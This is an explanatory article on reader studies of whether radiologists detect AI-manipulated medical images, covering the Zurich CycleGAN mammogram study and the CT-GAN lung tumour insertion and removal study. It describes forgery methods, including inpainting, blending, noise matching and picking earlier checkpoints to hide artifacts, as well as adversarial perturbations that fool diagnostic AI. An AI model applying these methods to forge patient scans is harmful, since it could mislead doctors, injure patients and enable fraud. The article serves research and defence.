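# Whether radiologists notice adversarially manipulated medical images

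## What radiologists are asked to notice and how it is measured

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used generative AI to add or erase signs of disease in such images, or to produce images of patients who do not exist. They have then run reader studies, in which clinicians ("readers") interpret a fixed set of images under specified conditions, to test whether they notice the manipulation. Someone who could alter a scan might defraud an insurer or send a healthy person to surgery, and the radiologist is usually the first doctor to look at the altered scan.

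Radiologists who do not expect fakes rarely notice them, and those who are warned do better, though their accuracy varies. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) gave three radiologists 80 lung scans without telling them that 60 were altered. One reader remarked on some noise in one scan, and nobody reported anything else abnormal. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) mixed real X-rays with ones ChatGPT had generated, and seven of 17 unwarned radiologists realised AI images were present. Once they knew, the 17 sorted real from fake with a mean accuracy of 75%. Individual readers ranged from 58% to 92%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

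Detecting a manipulated scan is a different task from diagnosing from it. A radiologist can accurately describe a forged tumour without suspecting that it is fake, and so misdiagnose the patient. Even a radiologist who suspects a forgery may not know what the original scan showed.

### One flat image or hundreds of slices

A chest X-ray is a single flat image in which the shadows of the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. In *GazeVaLM*, Wong, Tliba and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 radiologists and found that they spent an average of only 26.5 seconds diagnosing each X-ray.

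A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is also flat, but an examination consists of at least four images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast (*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*). The images are finely detailed. The originals used in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) measured up to 4096 by 3328 pixels. In a clinic, the radiologist compares the two views and the two sides, so a tumour that appears in one view but not the other would look odd. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' study could not make this comparison because they judged images one at a time and could not go back.

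A CT scan gives the radiologist far more to look at, because it records the body as a series of cross-sections to scroll through. In the trial where Mirsky and colleagues did not warn radiologists about tampering, the 80 scans contained 17,941 slices, or about 224 per scan, and the radiologists spent roughly ten minutes on each scan. A full lung scan can contain more than 157 million data points, while the forged tissue was inside a cube 32 points on a side.

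Seeing consecutive slices can also help radiologists detect fakes, because a real blood vessel continues from one slice to the next and a generated one may not. Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy*, showed five radiologists real and synthetic head-and-neck CT, both as single slices and as whole scans. The radiologists told them apart much better with whole scans, and agreement among them rose from 0.30 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. However, those fakes were synthetic throughout, so a fault could appear in any slice, whereas a real scan with one forged lump has far fewer places for a fault to appear.

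### Invisible noise, edited lesions and wholly synthetic images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, too small to see, that an attacker computes to make an AI model give a wrong output. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would push the model towards the wrong answer, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this on each image in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and tightly limited how much any one pixel could change. The accuracy of their model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays fell from 94.9% to zero. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a similar attack and had to amplify the noise tenfold to make it visible in print.

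No reader could see such noise, even in principle, but a reader might notice that the AI's answer does not fit the image. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a healthy chest X-ray with noise added, in which the model reports disease but the lungs still look healthy to a radiologist. The argument is weaker for borderline cases, where, as Finlayson and colleagues observe, specialists disagree about the true diagnosis.

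Lesion insertion and lesion removal alter a real patient's image so that it shows a disease the patient lacks or hides one the patient has. The change has to be visible because its purpose is to convince a doctor. The rest of the image is still the patient's own, so comparing it with earlier images is less likely to expose the forgery. A person could in principle notice the edit if it leaves a trace, such as an airway that stops abruptly, a border that does not line up, or a patch whose grain differs from its surroundings. An inserted lesion gives the radiologist an object to inspect, while a removal leaves only ordinary-looking tissue that does not draw the eye.

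A model generates a wholly synthetic image from scratch, without an original scan or a real patient, and its faults may lie anywhere. RSNA lists signs such as overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical, so a human could notice these images too. Zhou and colleagues argue that in a hospital, clinical notes and earlier scans would quickly alert a radiologist to an image of somebody else's body. Reader studies mostly withhold those records, which makes the task harder than it would be in practice.

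Some images are partly edited and partly newly generated. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose AI models to produce chest X-rays showing disease, sometimes from a text description alone and sometimes from the same text plus a real, normal X-ray. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the text-only images as fake but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, so starting from a real image seems to make a fake much harder to detect.

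### How a GAN and a diffusion model produce images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mix of real and generated ones are real. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more. Over many rounds, the generator's images come to resemble the real ones. The developer then keeps only the generator.

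A generator can learn to edit a real scan by filling in a missing region. Mirsky and colleagues blanked out the middle of a small cube of lung and trained one network to fill it in using examples with large nodules, and another using examples with only tiny benign ones. The first network therefore fills any hole with a tumour, and the second fills it with harmless tissue. Because GANs tend to become unstable on large images, Zhou and colleagues shrank their mammograms to 1728 by 1408 pixels or less before altering them. Shrinking also removes fine detail from both the real and fake images that radiologists read.

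A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer takes a real image and blends it with random noise in a known proportion:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

The image is almost intact when α is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when α is close to 0. The network estimates the noise, which can then be subtracted to recover the image. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by a text prompt such as "chest X-ray with pleural effusion". Tordjman and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both used fake chest X-rays from RoentGen, a Stanford diffusion model that generates images from text in this way.

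Diffusion models can also alter an existing image. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) compressed a real X-ray, added noise, and used a diffusion model to remove the noise, guided by a text prompt they had tuned to mislead a diagnostic AI. This method doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so its changes don't fit neatly into either invisible noise or visible edits. They also changed how clinicians read some of the images. Diffusion models typically make images too smooth, and the experts in the study by Ferreira and colleagues identified synthetic CT partly by its low contrast and faint blood vessels.

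### Diagnosing unwarned, diagnosing warned, and labelling

Reader studies set one or more of three tasks, and a result from one does not carry over to another.

In unwarned diagnosis, readers interpret the images as they would at work and do not know that any are fake. This comes closest to a real attack. It measures diagnosis directly, but it records noticing only if a reader volunteers a suspicion or mentions one in a questionnaire afterwards. According to RSNA, Tordjman and colleagues asked readers whether they had noticed anything unusual, and that wording is already a small hint.

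In warned diagnosis, readers know about the manipulation and must still diagnose the patient. Mirsky and colleagues tested this with 20 more CT scans, asking the same three radiologists to point out fake, real and removed nodules and rate their confidence. The altered scans still misled them more than half the time.

In labelling tasks, readers only say whether each image is real or fake, without giving a diagnosis. Many papers call this a visual Turing test. Zhou and colleagues let readers answer "real", "not real" or "unsure".

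Wong and colleagues showed the same 60 chest X-rays to the same radiologists twice, first to diagnose without being warned about fakes and then, ten days later on average, to label as real or fake. Time per image fell from 26.5 to 8.9 seconds, and the number of points where the eyes came to rest fell from about 76 to 27. Labelling accuracy was 80.1%, but this is weak evidence of how many fakes the radiologists would have caught while diagnosing, because looking for signs of forgery for nine seconds is a different task from looking for pneumonia for 26. Having seen every image before may also have raised their accuracy, although another radiologist had already discarded the fakes with gross errors, which probably made the task harder.

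Radiologists can diagnose an image accurately without noticing that it is fake. In the ChatGPT study, diagnostic accuracy was about 92% for both real and fake X-rays, according to JUCM, the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*. For a wholly synthetic image, a "correct" diagnosis only means that the reader named the disease the image was meant to show.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC

The detection rate is the share of fake images that a reader calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real images that the reader calls fake. Suppose three readers each label 100 real and 100 fake images.

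| Invented reader | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% |
| Ben | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| Carla | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

A detection rate shows that a radiologist can tell manipulated images from real ones only when it is well above the false alarm rate. Anna and Ben both have a detection rate of 70%. Anna can tell the images apart, but Ben calls 70% of images fake whether or not they have been manipulated. Carla has a perfect detection rate because she calls every image fake.

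The four radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues detected 45.0% of the fakes with 7.6% false alarms. They missed more than half, but when they called an image fake, that was good evidence that it was. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists called 19.3% of synthetic brain MRI images and 16.7% of real ones fake, which is close to guessing. In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a single radiologist judged lung nodules twice. Detection fell from 60% to 56% while false alarms rose from 28% to 44%, so the reader lost most of the ability to tell fake from real.

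Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reader's errors were missed fakes or false alarms. With equal numbers of real and fake images, 75% accuracy could mean that a reader caught half the fakes and raised no false alarms, or caught 90% of the fakes and called 40% of the real images fake. False alarms also have their own causes. The radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) tended to mistake real X-rays for synthetic ones when the images showed pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips.

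False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where fakes are presumably rare. If 10 scans in 10,000 were fake, Anna would catch 7 of them and wrongly flag 999 real ones, so fewer than 1% of the scans she flagged would be fake.

Readers can also rate how suspicious each image looks. For example, Anna might rate 40 of the fakes "surely fake" and 30 "perhaps fake", while rating two real images "surely fake" and eight "perhaps fake". Counting only "surely fake" gives her 40% detection with 2% false alarms, and counting both ratings gives 70% with 10%. The ROC curve plots detection against false alarms at every such cut-off, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that Anna finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image, with ties counting as half. Hers is about 0.81, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

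Researchers also use AUC to evaluate diagnostic AI models, usually to measure how well they distinguish scans that show disease from healthy ones. A high AUC on ordinary scans is therefore not evidence that a model could recognise a forged one.

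## Small mammograms altered in Zurich, 2018

Becker, Jendele and colleagues at University Hospital Zurich and ETH Zurich ran an early test of whether AI could add or remove signs of breast cancer in mammograms without radiologists noticing (*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, 2018). They trained a GAN on 680 mammograms (318 with possibly cancerous masses and 362 healthy) from 334 patients. Three radiologists read a mix of original and altered images in two sessions. On very small images, two of the three could not tell which had been altered, and only one made noticeably worse diagnoses. On somewhat larger images, all three easily spotted the alterations, but their cancer ratings became less accurate.

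The team chose mammograms partly for convenience, because a patient has far fewer mammogram images than a CT scan has slices, as Becker explained in Inside Science's *Neural Networks Can Manipulate Mammograms and Fool Radiologists* (2018).

### Translating "healthy" into "cancer" without matched pairs

A network can learn to add a tumour from matched pairs of images that show the same breast from the same angle, with and without cancer, but such pairs are very hard to find. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two separate collections of images. In one demonstration, it turns horses into zebras, for which no matched photographs could exist.

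CycleGAN has two generators and two discriminators. In the Zurich study, one generator (G) turned healthy mammograms into cancerous-looking ones, and the other (F) did the reverse. Each generator had its own discriminator, which compared its output with real images from the collection it was meant to imitate. With nothing more than that, G could ignore the mammogram it received and produce a convincing picture of somebody else's breast. CycleGAN therefore also requires that a translation there and back should return the original image, and training penalises any difference:

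cycle penalty = |F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a healthy mammogram, y is a cancerous one, and the bars mean the total difference in pixel values. The penalty pushes G to preserve the patient's anatomy, because F has to rebuild the original from G's output. Zhu and colleagues gave this penalty ten times the weight of the loss from the discriminators.

This procedure includes no definition of cancer, and training rewards any change that makes an image more typical of the other collection. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed with brain MRI that such training can add or remove tumours. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of MRI image into another, which should leave tumours unchanged, and varied the share of tumour images in the target collection from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, a small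 classifier standing in for a doctor detected tumours in more of the converted images. When the target collection contained no tumours, the network erased them. By contrast, the CycleGANs in *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* learned from collections that differed in breast density, and they made breasts look denser but left the masses in place.

Becker and colleagues watched the Zurich network's output during training and saw it adjust brightness and contrast first. It then added or removed glandular tissue, which changed the overall density of the breast, and later began to thicken the skin, a possible sign of cancer. Only after that did it add and remove distinct masses. The team judged these changes by eye and did not measure them. The network probably learned in this order because brightness and density affect most of the image, so a generator benefits from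 copying them straight away, while a mass is small and sits in a different place in every patient. Zhu and colleagues had a similar experience with photographs. CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colour and texture but had little success with changes of shape, such as turning a dog into a cat.

Once the network began producing masses, it tended to build them on existing features, such as an island of breast tissue or a benign calcification. The team found the added masses somewhat more realistic than the removals. The method did not transfer easily to three dimensions. Mirsky and colleagues tried CycleGAN on CT scans, found that it could not add realistic cancer, and switched to filling in a blanked-out cube.

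### Sixty images at 256 × 256 pixels

For the low-resolution session, the team picked 30 original and 30 altered images at random. Each reader saw both the original and the altered version of 20 mammograms, in random order. Two of the three radiologists had five years of experience, and the third was a fellow in the sixth year of training after medical school. They knew that a computer had modified some of the images, but not the purpose of the study or how many images showed cancer. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recall each patient for further tests, and labelled each image real or modified.

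Becker and colleagues scored the cancer ratings against the patient's true condition, so a mammogram still counted as cancer after the network had erased the tumour. If the network had perfectly made healthy mammograms look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy, a reader with an AUC of 0.85 on the originals would therefore have scored about 0.15 on the altered images.

One of the experienced radiologists became worse at separating patients with and without cancer, scoring 0.85 on the original images and 0.63 on the altered ones, though the drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The other two did about as well as before, going from 0.75 to 0.77 and from 0.67 to 0.69, so for them the network had largely failed to hide or imitate the disease.

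The radiologist whose diagnoses suffered was also the only one who beat chance at spotting the modifications, with an AUC of 0.66. Because the answers were yes or no and half the images were modified, this corresponds to about 40 correct labels out of 60. The others scored 0.48 and 0.50.

The RSNA conference abstract, *Generative Neural Network Inserting or Removing Cancer into Mammograms Fools Radiologists*, describes this reader as the most experienced of the three. Three readers are too few to show that experience makes a radiologist easier to fool, and the reader with the best score on the originals had the most room for that score to drop.

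### Seventy-two images at 512 × 408 pixels

The team then trained a new CycleGAN on images with about three times as many pixels and tested the radiologists on 72 images, half of them from cancer patients. Some of the 72 came from a private collection that the team had not used for training, and these misled the radiologists about as much as the rest.

All three radiologists rated cancer less accurately on the altered images:

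| Reader | Cancer AUC, original images | Cancer AUC, altered images | Drop | p-value of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Reader 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Reader 3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Only the third reader's drop is statistically significant on its own. Becker and colleagues combined the three results into a p-value of 0.008, but their method assumes independent tests, and all three readers judged the same images. The evidence for a real drop is decent but weaker than a p-value of 0.008 would normally mean.

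The same readers now identified the altered images with AUCs of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97. They recognised that software had changed a mammogram but still gave it a misleading cancer rating. This is possible because a radiologist who sees a grid pattern across a breast can tell that the image is altered but not what the original looked like. The mass in the middle might have been added, or it might be real and the alteration somewhere else.

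The network's changes were always meant to make healthy breasts look cancerous or cancerous ones look healthy, so a reader who understood this could have reversed the diagnosis on every image that looked modified. None of the readers seems to have done so consistently, perhaps because they were asked how likely they would be to recall the patient and so rated whatever they could see. The ratings show that the altered images looked misleading even to people who could tell they were altered, but not that a radiologist in a clinic would have acted on them instead of, say, ordering a repeat mammogram.

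The alterations may also have misled the readers more than the table suggests. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?*, a trade news report on the version published in the *European Journal of Radiology*, the cancer AUC was 0.80 on the original images and 0.37 on the altered ones. The figures in the table average 0.80 and 0.63. Since 0.37 is 1 minus 0.63, the two versions probably describe the same ratings, with the scale reversed in one of them. If 0.37 is right, the alterations reversed the readers' judgement, so that they tended to find images of healthy patients more suspicious than images of cancer patients. If 0.63 is right, the alterations only made the readers less able to tell the two groups apart.

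The near-perfect detection is harder to interpret because more than the image size had changed. By this session the radiologists knew the results of the earlier one, that CycleGAN had made the alterations, and roughly which artifacts to expect. The team also asked them to rate the artifacts on a five-point scale, where before they had only answered real or modified. Larger images probably did make the artifacts easier to see, but the study can't separate that effect from those of the radiologists' prior knowledge and the new rating task. To separate them, the team would have had to show the small images to equally well-informed readers too. Other reader studies conflict on whether higher resolution helps.

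Accounts of the study disagree about whether it fooled radiologists, largely because "fooled" can mean either that they missed the alterations or that their diagnoses got worse. RSNA's press release *Researchers Aim to Prevent Medical Imaging Cyberattacks* (2018) covers only the small images and reports that none of the three radiologists could reliably tell altered images from genuine ones. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of AI in cancer imaging, also says the method can fool radiologists at low resolution. AuntMinnieEurope concluded that the technology could not yet fool them, because they spotted the larger fakes. However, the radiologists' diagnoses hardly changed on average on the small images and became clearly worse on the larger ones, where they noticed the alterations.

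### The checkerboard pattern

The most recognisable artifact was a faint checkerboard grid over the altered image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain its origin in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. An image generator commonly works on a small, compressed version of the picture and then enlarges it. As it does so, each point in the small version contributes to a square of pixels in the larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide but start only two pixels apart, neighbouring squares overlap. Along any row, every other pixel then receives contributions from two squares, while the pixels in between receive one. The same happens down the columns, so some pixels receive four contributions and others only one. This produces a regular pattern of uneven brightness. Generators often enlarge an image in several stages, which can add further patterns at different scales.

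A network can in theory learn to even out the overlaps, but in practice it rarely does so completely. Odena and colleagues recommend enlarging the image by copying neighbouring pixels before the network processes it. In their own GANs, this removed the checkerboards.

After 160,000 training steps on the small images, the grid was so prominent that people could easily spot the altered mammograms, so Becker and colleagues used an earlier version of the network to make the images for the radiologists. A real attacker could do the same. Using an earlier version did not work for the larger images. The grid seemed to strengthen after 45,000 to 50,000 steps, but the radiologists were about as good at spotting images from step 35,000 as from step 70,000.

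Becker and colleagues give two reasons why the larger images came out worse. Finer texture requires more careful changes, and 680 mammograms are very few to learn from, compared with about 14 million images in ImageNet, which researchers commonly use to train image-recognition systems. In another GAN project, *Impact of GAN artifacts for simulating mammograms on identifying mammographically occult cancer*, a radiologist reviewed simulated mammograms for 333 cases and also found checkerboards, along with three other types of artifact.

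Members of the Zurich team tried the recommended fix in a follow-up, *Adversarial Augmentation for Enhancing Classification of Mammography Images* (Jendele, Skopek and colleagues, 2019). They changed how their CycleGAN enlarged images but still got checkerboards, as well as S-shaped marks. The enlargement step may not have been the only cause, since Odena and colleagues had found that the corrections a discriminator passes to the generator can also introduce the checkerboard pattern.

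The full title of the 2018 conference abstract claimed that the method also fooled "Deep Learning", but only the follow-up tested it on a diagnostic AI. Jendele and colleagues altered mammograms that their AI had classified correctly, working at 256 × 204 pixels, and the AI changed its answer on about 38% of them. When they added GAN-made images to its training data, the figure was about 31%, but it varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. No radiologists read these images, so it's unclear whether they would have done better than the AI.

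Even the larger Zurich images, at 512 × 408 pixels, had only about 209,000 pixels, while a 4096 × 3328 clinical mammogram has 13.6 million. In the 256 × 256 versions, each pixel corresponds to roughly 200 pixels of such a mammogram. The team used only originals whose masses were still visible at the reduced size, but the lost detail may partly explain the readers' modest scores, as low as 0.67, on unaltered images.

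Becker and colleagues could have kept the full detail by training on small patches, but they wanted to see where in the whole breast the network would place its changes. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection*, by other researchers, describes a CycleGAN that adds and removes lesions in patches of mammograms. Jarrel Seah, a researcher in Melbourne who was not involved in the Zurich study, told Inside Science that the interesting part was how few images the network had needed. In November 2018, Becker expected that such an attack would not be feasible for at least five years, according to RSNA. By 2021, Zhou and colleagues in Pittsburgh were altering mammograms with up to 11 times as many pixels as the larger Zurich images.

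## Lung CT scans with tumours added or removed, 2019

Mirsky and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, used a method they called CT-GAN to alter small pieces of lung CT scans. The CycleGAN in the Zurich study, by contrast, redrew the whole mammogram and left a grid pattern across it. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering each read 30 scans with tumours added and 30 with tumours removed. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings of scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 81 of the 90 readings of scans with removed tumours. When later warned about the tampering, they doubted more of the added tumours but were hardly better at detecting the removals.

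Mirsky and colleagues presented the study in August 2019 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. They chose lung cancer because it is common and kills more people than any other cancer. It often appears on CT as a nodule, a round lump of tissue. Most nodules under 8 mm are benign, but larger ones may be cancer, so an attacker can change a diagnosis by adding or erasing one large nodule. A false tumour can harm even a patient who never has surgery, because doctors usually order repeated scans of a large nodule to see whether it grows.

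### How CT-GAN refills a small cube of lung

A simpler way to forge a tumour is to paste in one copied from another patient's scan, but Mirsky and colleagues explain why a radiologist might notice. Each CT scanner produces its own local pattern of noise, so the noise in the pasted piece differs from that in the tissue around it. Tumours are also often attached to the chest wall or an airway, so a copied tumour would have to join up with the new patient's surrounding tissue in every slice it passes through. Copying a tumour from elsewhere in the same scan avoids the mismatched noise but leaves two identical tumours, and radiologists look closely at each one they find.

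CT-GAN cuts out a small cube of the scan, blanks out the middle eighth of its volume, and fills the hole with new tissue generated to fit the spot. The generator adds a tumour if it was trained on large nodules, or harmless tissue if it was trained on tiny benign ones.

The filling fits its surroundings because both the generator and the discriminator receive the tissue around the hole as input. The generator can therefore continue a blood vessel that enters the hole on one side and leaves on the other. The discriminator evaluates the filling together with the surrounding tissue, so a vessel that ends abruptly at the border counts against the generator during training, as an unrealistic tumour does.

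The program doesn't simply drop the finished cube back into the scan, which could leave a visible edge. It blends the two versions point by point:

new value = w × generated value + (1 − w) × original value

The weight w is highest at the centre of the cube and falls towards its sides, so the generated tissue fades into the real scan. The weight also depends on tissue density, so when the program adds a tumour, it carries over the dense lump but leaves much of the airy lung around it unchanged.

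Scans differ in their proportions, so the program stretches each cube to a standard shape before the network processes it and then stretches it back. This blurs the cube, and a smooth patch could look out of place in a grainy scan. To hide the blur, the team measured the strength of the noise in the original cube and added random noise of the same strength. This matches the amount of grain but not necessarily its pattern, and in at least one scan the team added too much noise.

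Working on small cubes also let the networks learn from few examples. The team used a public collection of 888 lung scans, which contained only 169 nodules of the size they wanted to add (10 to 16 mm). They flipped, shifted and rotated these to produce 11,323 training examples. For removals, they produced 58,089 examples from 867 tiny nodules. Becker and colleagues had 680 mammograms, but their network had to learn the appearance of an entire breast.

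### Eighty scans without a warning

The unwarned trial used 80 complete scans. The team added one to four nodules to each of 30 scans from patients without cancer, and removed every nodule from 30 scans from patients with cancer. The remaining 20 were untouched, half with cancer and half without. Three quarters of the scans were altered, a far higher share than would occur in any hospital.

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. Without telling them the purpose of the experiment, the team asked them to find and diagnose nodules wider than 3 mm. The team also ran the same scans through a lung cancer screening model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a $1 million competition to diagnose lung cancer from CT.

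| Reader | Added tumours: diagnosed with cancer | Removed tumours: diagnosed as healthy | Untouched scans: diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 (2 years) | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 19 of 20 |
| Radiologist 2 (5 years) | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Radiologist 3 (7 years) | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Screening AI | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 20 of 20 |

Added tumours misled the radiologists in 98.9% of readings, and removals misled them in 90%. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans, so poor skill at reading lung CT does not explain their errors on the altered ones.

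The AI and the most experienced radiologist performed equally. CT-GAN, which was trained without the screening model, produced scans that looked like a cancer patient's and misled both the AI and the radiologists, whereas an attack with invisible noise would have misled only the AI. A radiologist checking the AI's answers on the 30 scans with added tumours would have corrected at most one.

The few correct diagnoses on altered scans are poor evidence that radiologists noticed the tampering. In one scan with a tumour removed, the team had added so much noise that the patch resembled ground-glass cancer, a hazy type of tumour. The radiologist correctly reported that the patient had cancer, but had mistaken the noise for a tumour. In one scan with a tumour added, the radiologist reached the correct diagnosis by overlooking the added tumour.

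The results were similar when counted by individual nodule. The radiologists found 98 of 102 added nodules (96%) but only 60 of 69 real ones in the untouched scans (87%). The added nodules were probably easier to find because they were large, averaging 14.4 mm, while the real ones included smaller nodules. The radiologists also reported cancer at nine of the 183 places where a nodule had been removed.

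The radiologist with five years of experience made the only remark about noise in 180 readings of altered scans. It concerned the image quality of a scan with a tumour removed, rather than a suspicion of forgery.

### Twenty scans with a warning

In the trial where the radiologists were warned, the 20 scans included five of each kind. The radiologists had to mark real, fake and removed nodules and rate their confidence.

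After the warning, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. Each percentage is based on only 15 readings, five scans read by three radiologists, so one different answer would change it by about seven points. The fall from 99% to 60% for added tumours is large enough that the warning probably had an effect, but the change from 90% to 87% for removed tumours could easily be chance.

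The radiologists were also about 61% accurate at telling added tumours from real ones, and about 39% accurate at telling removals from untouched tissue. Both figures look as though they measure how many fakes the readers caught, but the 39% is an average that includes untouched places they correctly left alone. The counts behind it are worse:

| Reader | Removals marked as removals | Untouched places marked as removals |
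|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 7 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 2 of 30 (7%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |

The detection rate was lower than the false alarm rate, so there is no sign that the radiologists could see where a tumour had been. There were too few readings to show that radiologists are worse than chance. A reader who never marked a removal would have been right about all 23 untouched places and wrong about all 30 removals, for an accuracy of 43%, which is slightly higher than the radiologists' accuracy.

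The warned radiologists' 61% accuracy was no higher than that of a reader who suspected nothing. The 20 scans contained 12 real tumours and seven added ones, so a reader who found them all and called every one real would have been about 63% accurate. The warned radiologists did call some of the added tumours fake, which is why they misdiagnosed fewer of those patients, but they must have called roughly as many real tumours fake. The warning seems to have made them more suspicious in general without making them much better at telling which tumours were fake. Their low confidence ratings suggest that they knew this.

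In a hospital, dismissing a real tumour as a forgery could be at least as harmful as believing a fake one. The patient may lose months of treatment, whereas a fake tumour may lead to needless scans or surgery.

### Tumours pasted in by hand

These results could mean that CT-GAN's forgeries are convincing, or that radiologists are bad at recognising any forgery. To test this, Mirsky and colleagues showed one radiologist cruder fakes, made by pasting tumours into scans. The radiologist caught all 10 but also called three real scans fake.

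This supports the first explanation. A radiologist who looks for mismatched noise and cut edges can see them, but CT-GAN's refilling and blending seem to remove most signs that a tumour was pasted in. Warning radiologists might therefore protect a hospital that faces only careless forgers.

However, only one person took part in the comparison, and the three false alarms show that this reader was quick to suspect forgery, so the perfect score overstates how easy pasted tumours are to recognise. The comparison also included only added tumours, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist could spot a crude removal.

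### Why the published percentages differ

Accounts of the study quote different success rates because Mirsky and colleagues report one set in their introduction and another in their results. The fractions in this table reproduce each percentage.

| Trial and alteration | Introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarned, tumour added | 99% (89 of 90) | 99.2% (119 of 120) |
| Unwarned, tumour removed | 94% (85 of 90) | 95.8% (115 of 120) |
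| Warned, tumour added | 60% (9 of 15) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Warned, tumour removed | 87% (13 of 15) | 90% (18 of 20) |

The percentages in the introduction appear to cover only the three radiologists, while those in the results section appear to include the AI as a fourth reader that the attack fooled every time. Including the AI would add 30 successes out of 30 to each unwarned figure and five out of five to each warned one. Mirsky and colleagues do not say they calculated the percentages this way, but it fits all four rows.

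The introduction's figures are better for judging human readers because they exclude the AI screening model. This matters most in the trial where readers were warned, since a warning cannot affect the model. Including the model raises the failure rate for added tumours from 60% to 70%, which makes the warning look less useful than it was.

Neither set matches the paper's own detailed counts for unwarned removals. In those counts, removals misled the radiologists in 81 of 90 readings (90%), not 85, and misled the AI in 26 of 30 scans, not all 30. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but the team may have decided not to count some "correct" diagnoses, such as the one prompted by a noisy patch. The detailed counts are safer to use because they list each reader separately. The overall finding is the same either way, but the often repeated claim that the AI was completely fooled is doubtful.

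### Why a missing tumour is harder to notice

A radiologist can inspect an added tumour, but a removed one leaves lung that looks normal, as almost all of the lung does. Each cube that CT-GAN edits is about 0.02% of a full lung scan, and the team removed about two nodules per patient, so even a radiologist who has been warned about tampering has no obvious place to start looking.

The radiologists overlooked nine of the 69 real nodules in the untouched scans, so a nodule that one doctor reported and another cannot find is not necessarily a sign of tampering. A clean scan also usually ends the investigation, whereas a false tumour leads to further tests, any of which might show that nothing is there. An earlier scan could help, because a 12 mm nodule that was there last year and disappeared without treatment would need explaining. A digital signature would also help, because it shows whether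 a file has changed since the scanner produced it, even if the change is not visible.

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the unwarned radiologists may also have reported so little because of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a different task. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known example in radiology, a study from Harvard's Visual Attention Lab. Researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in five lung CTs. In the last one they had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five slices. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. In a later University of Utah study, covered by the trade magazine Radiology Today, experienced radiologists looking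 for one abnormality sometimes completely missed another.

It is less clear that inattentional blindness explains the CT-GAN results. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 articles and concluded that most of the studies could not distinguish inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing something. They set three conditions for a proper test. The object must be entirely unexpected, and only its first appearance counts, because anyone who notices it will watch for more. The main task must not require people to detect the object. The researchers must measure noticing directly, for example by asking participants what they saw.

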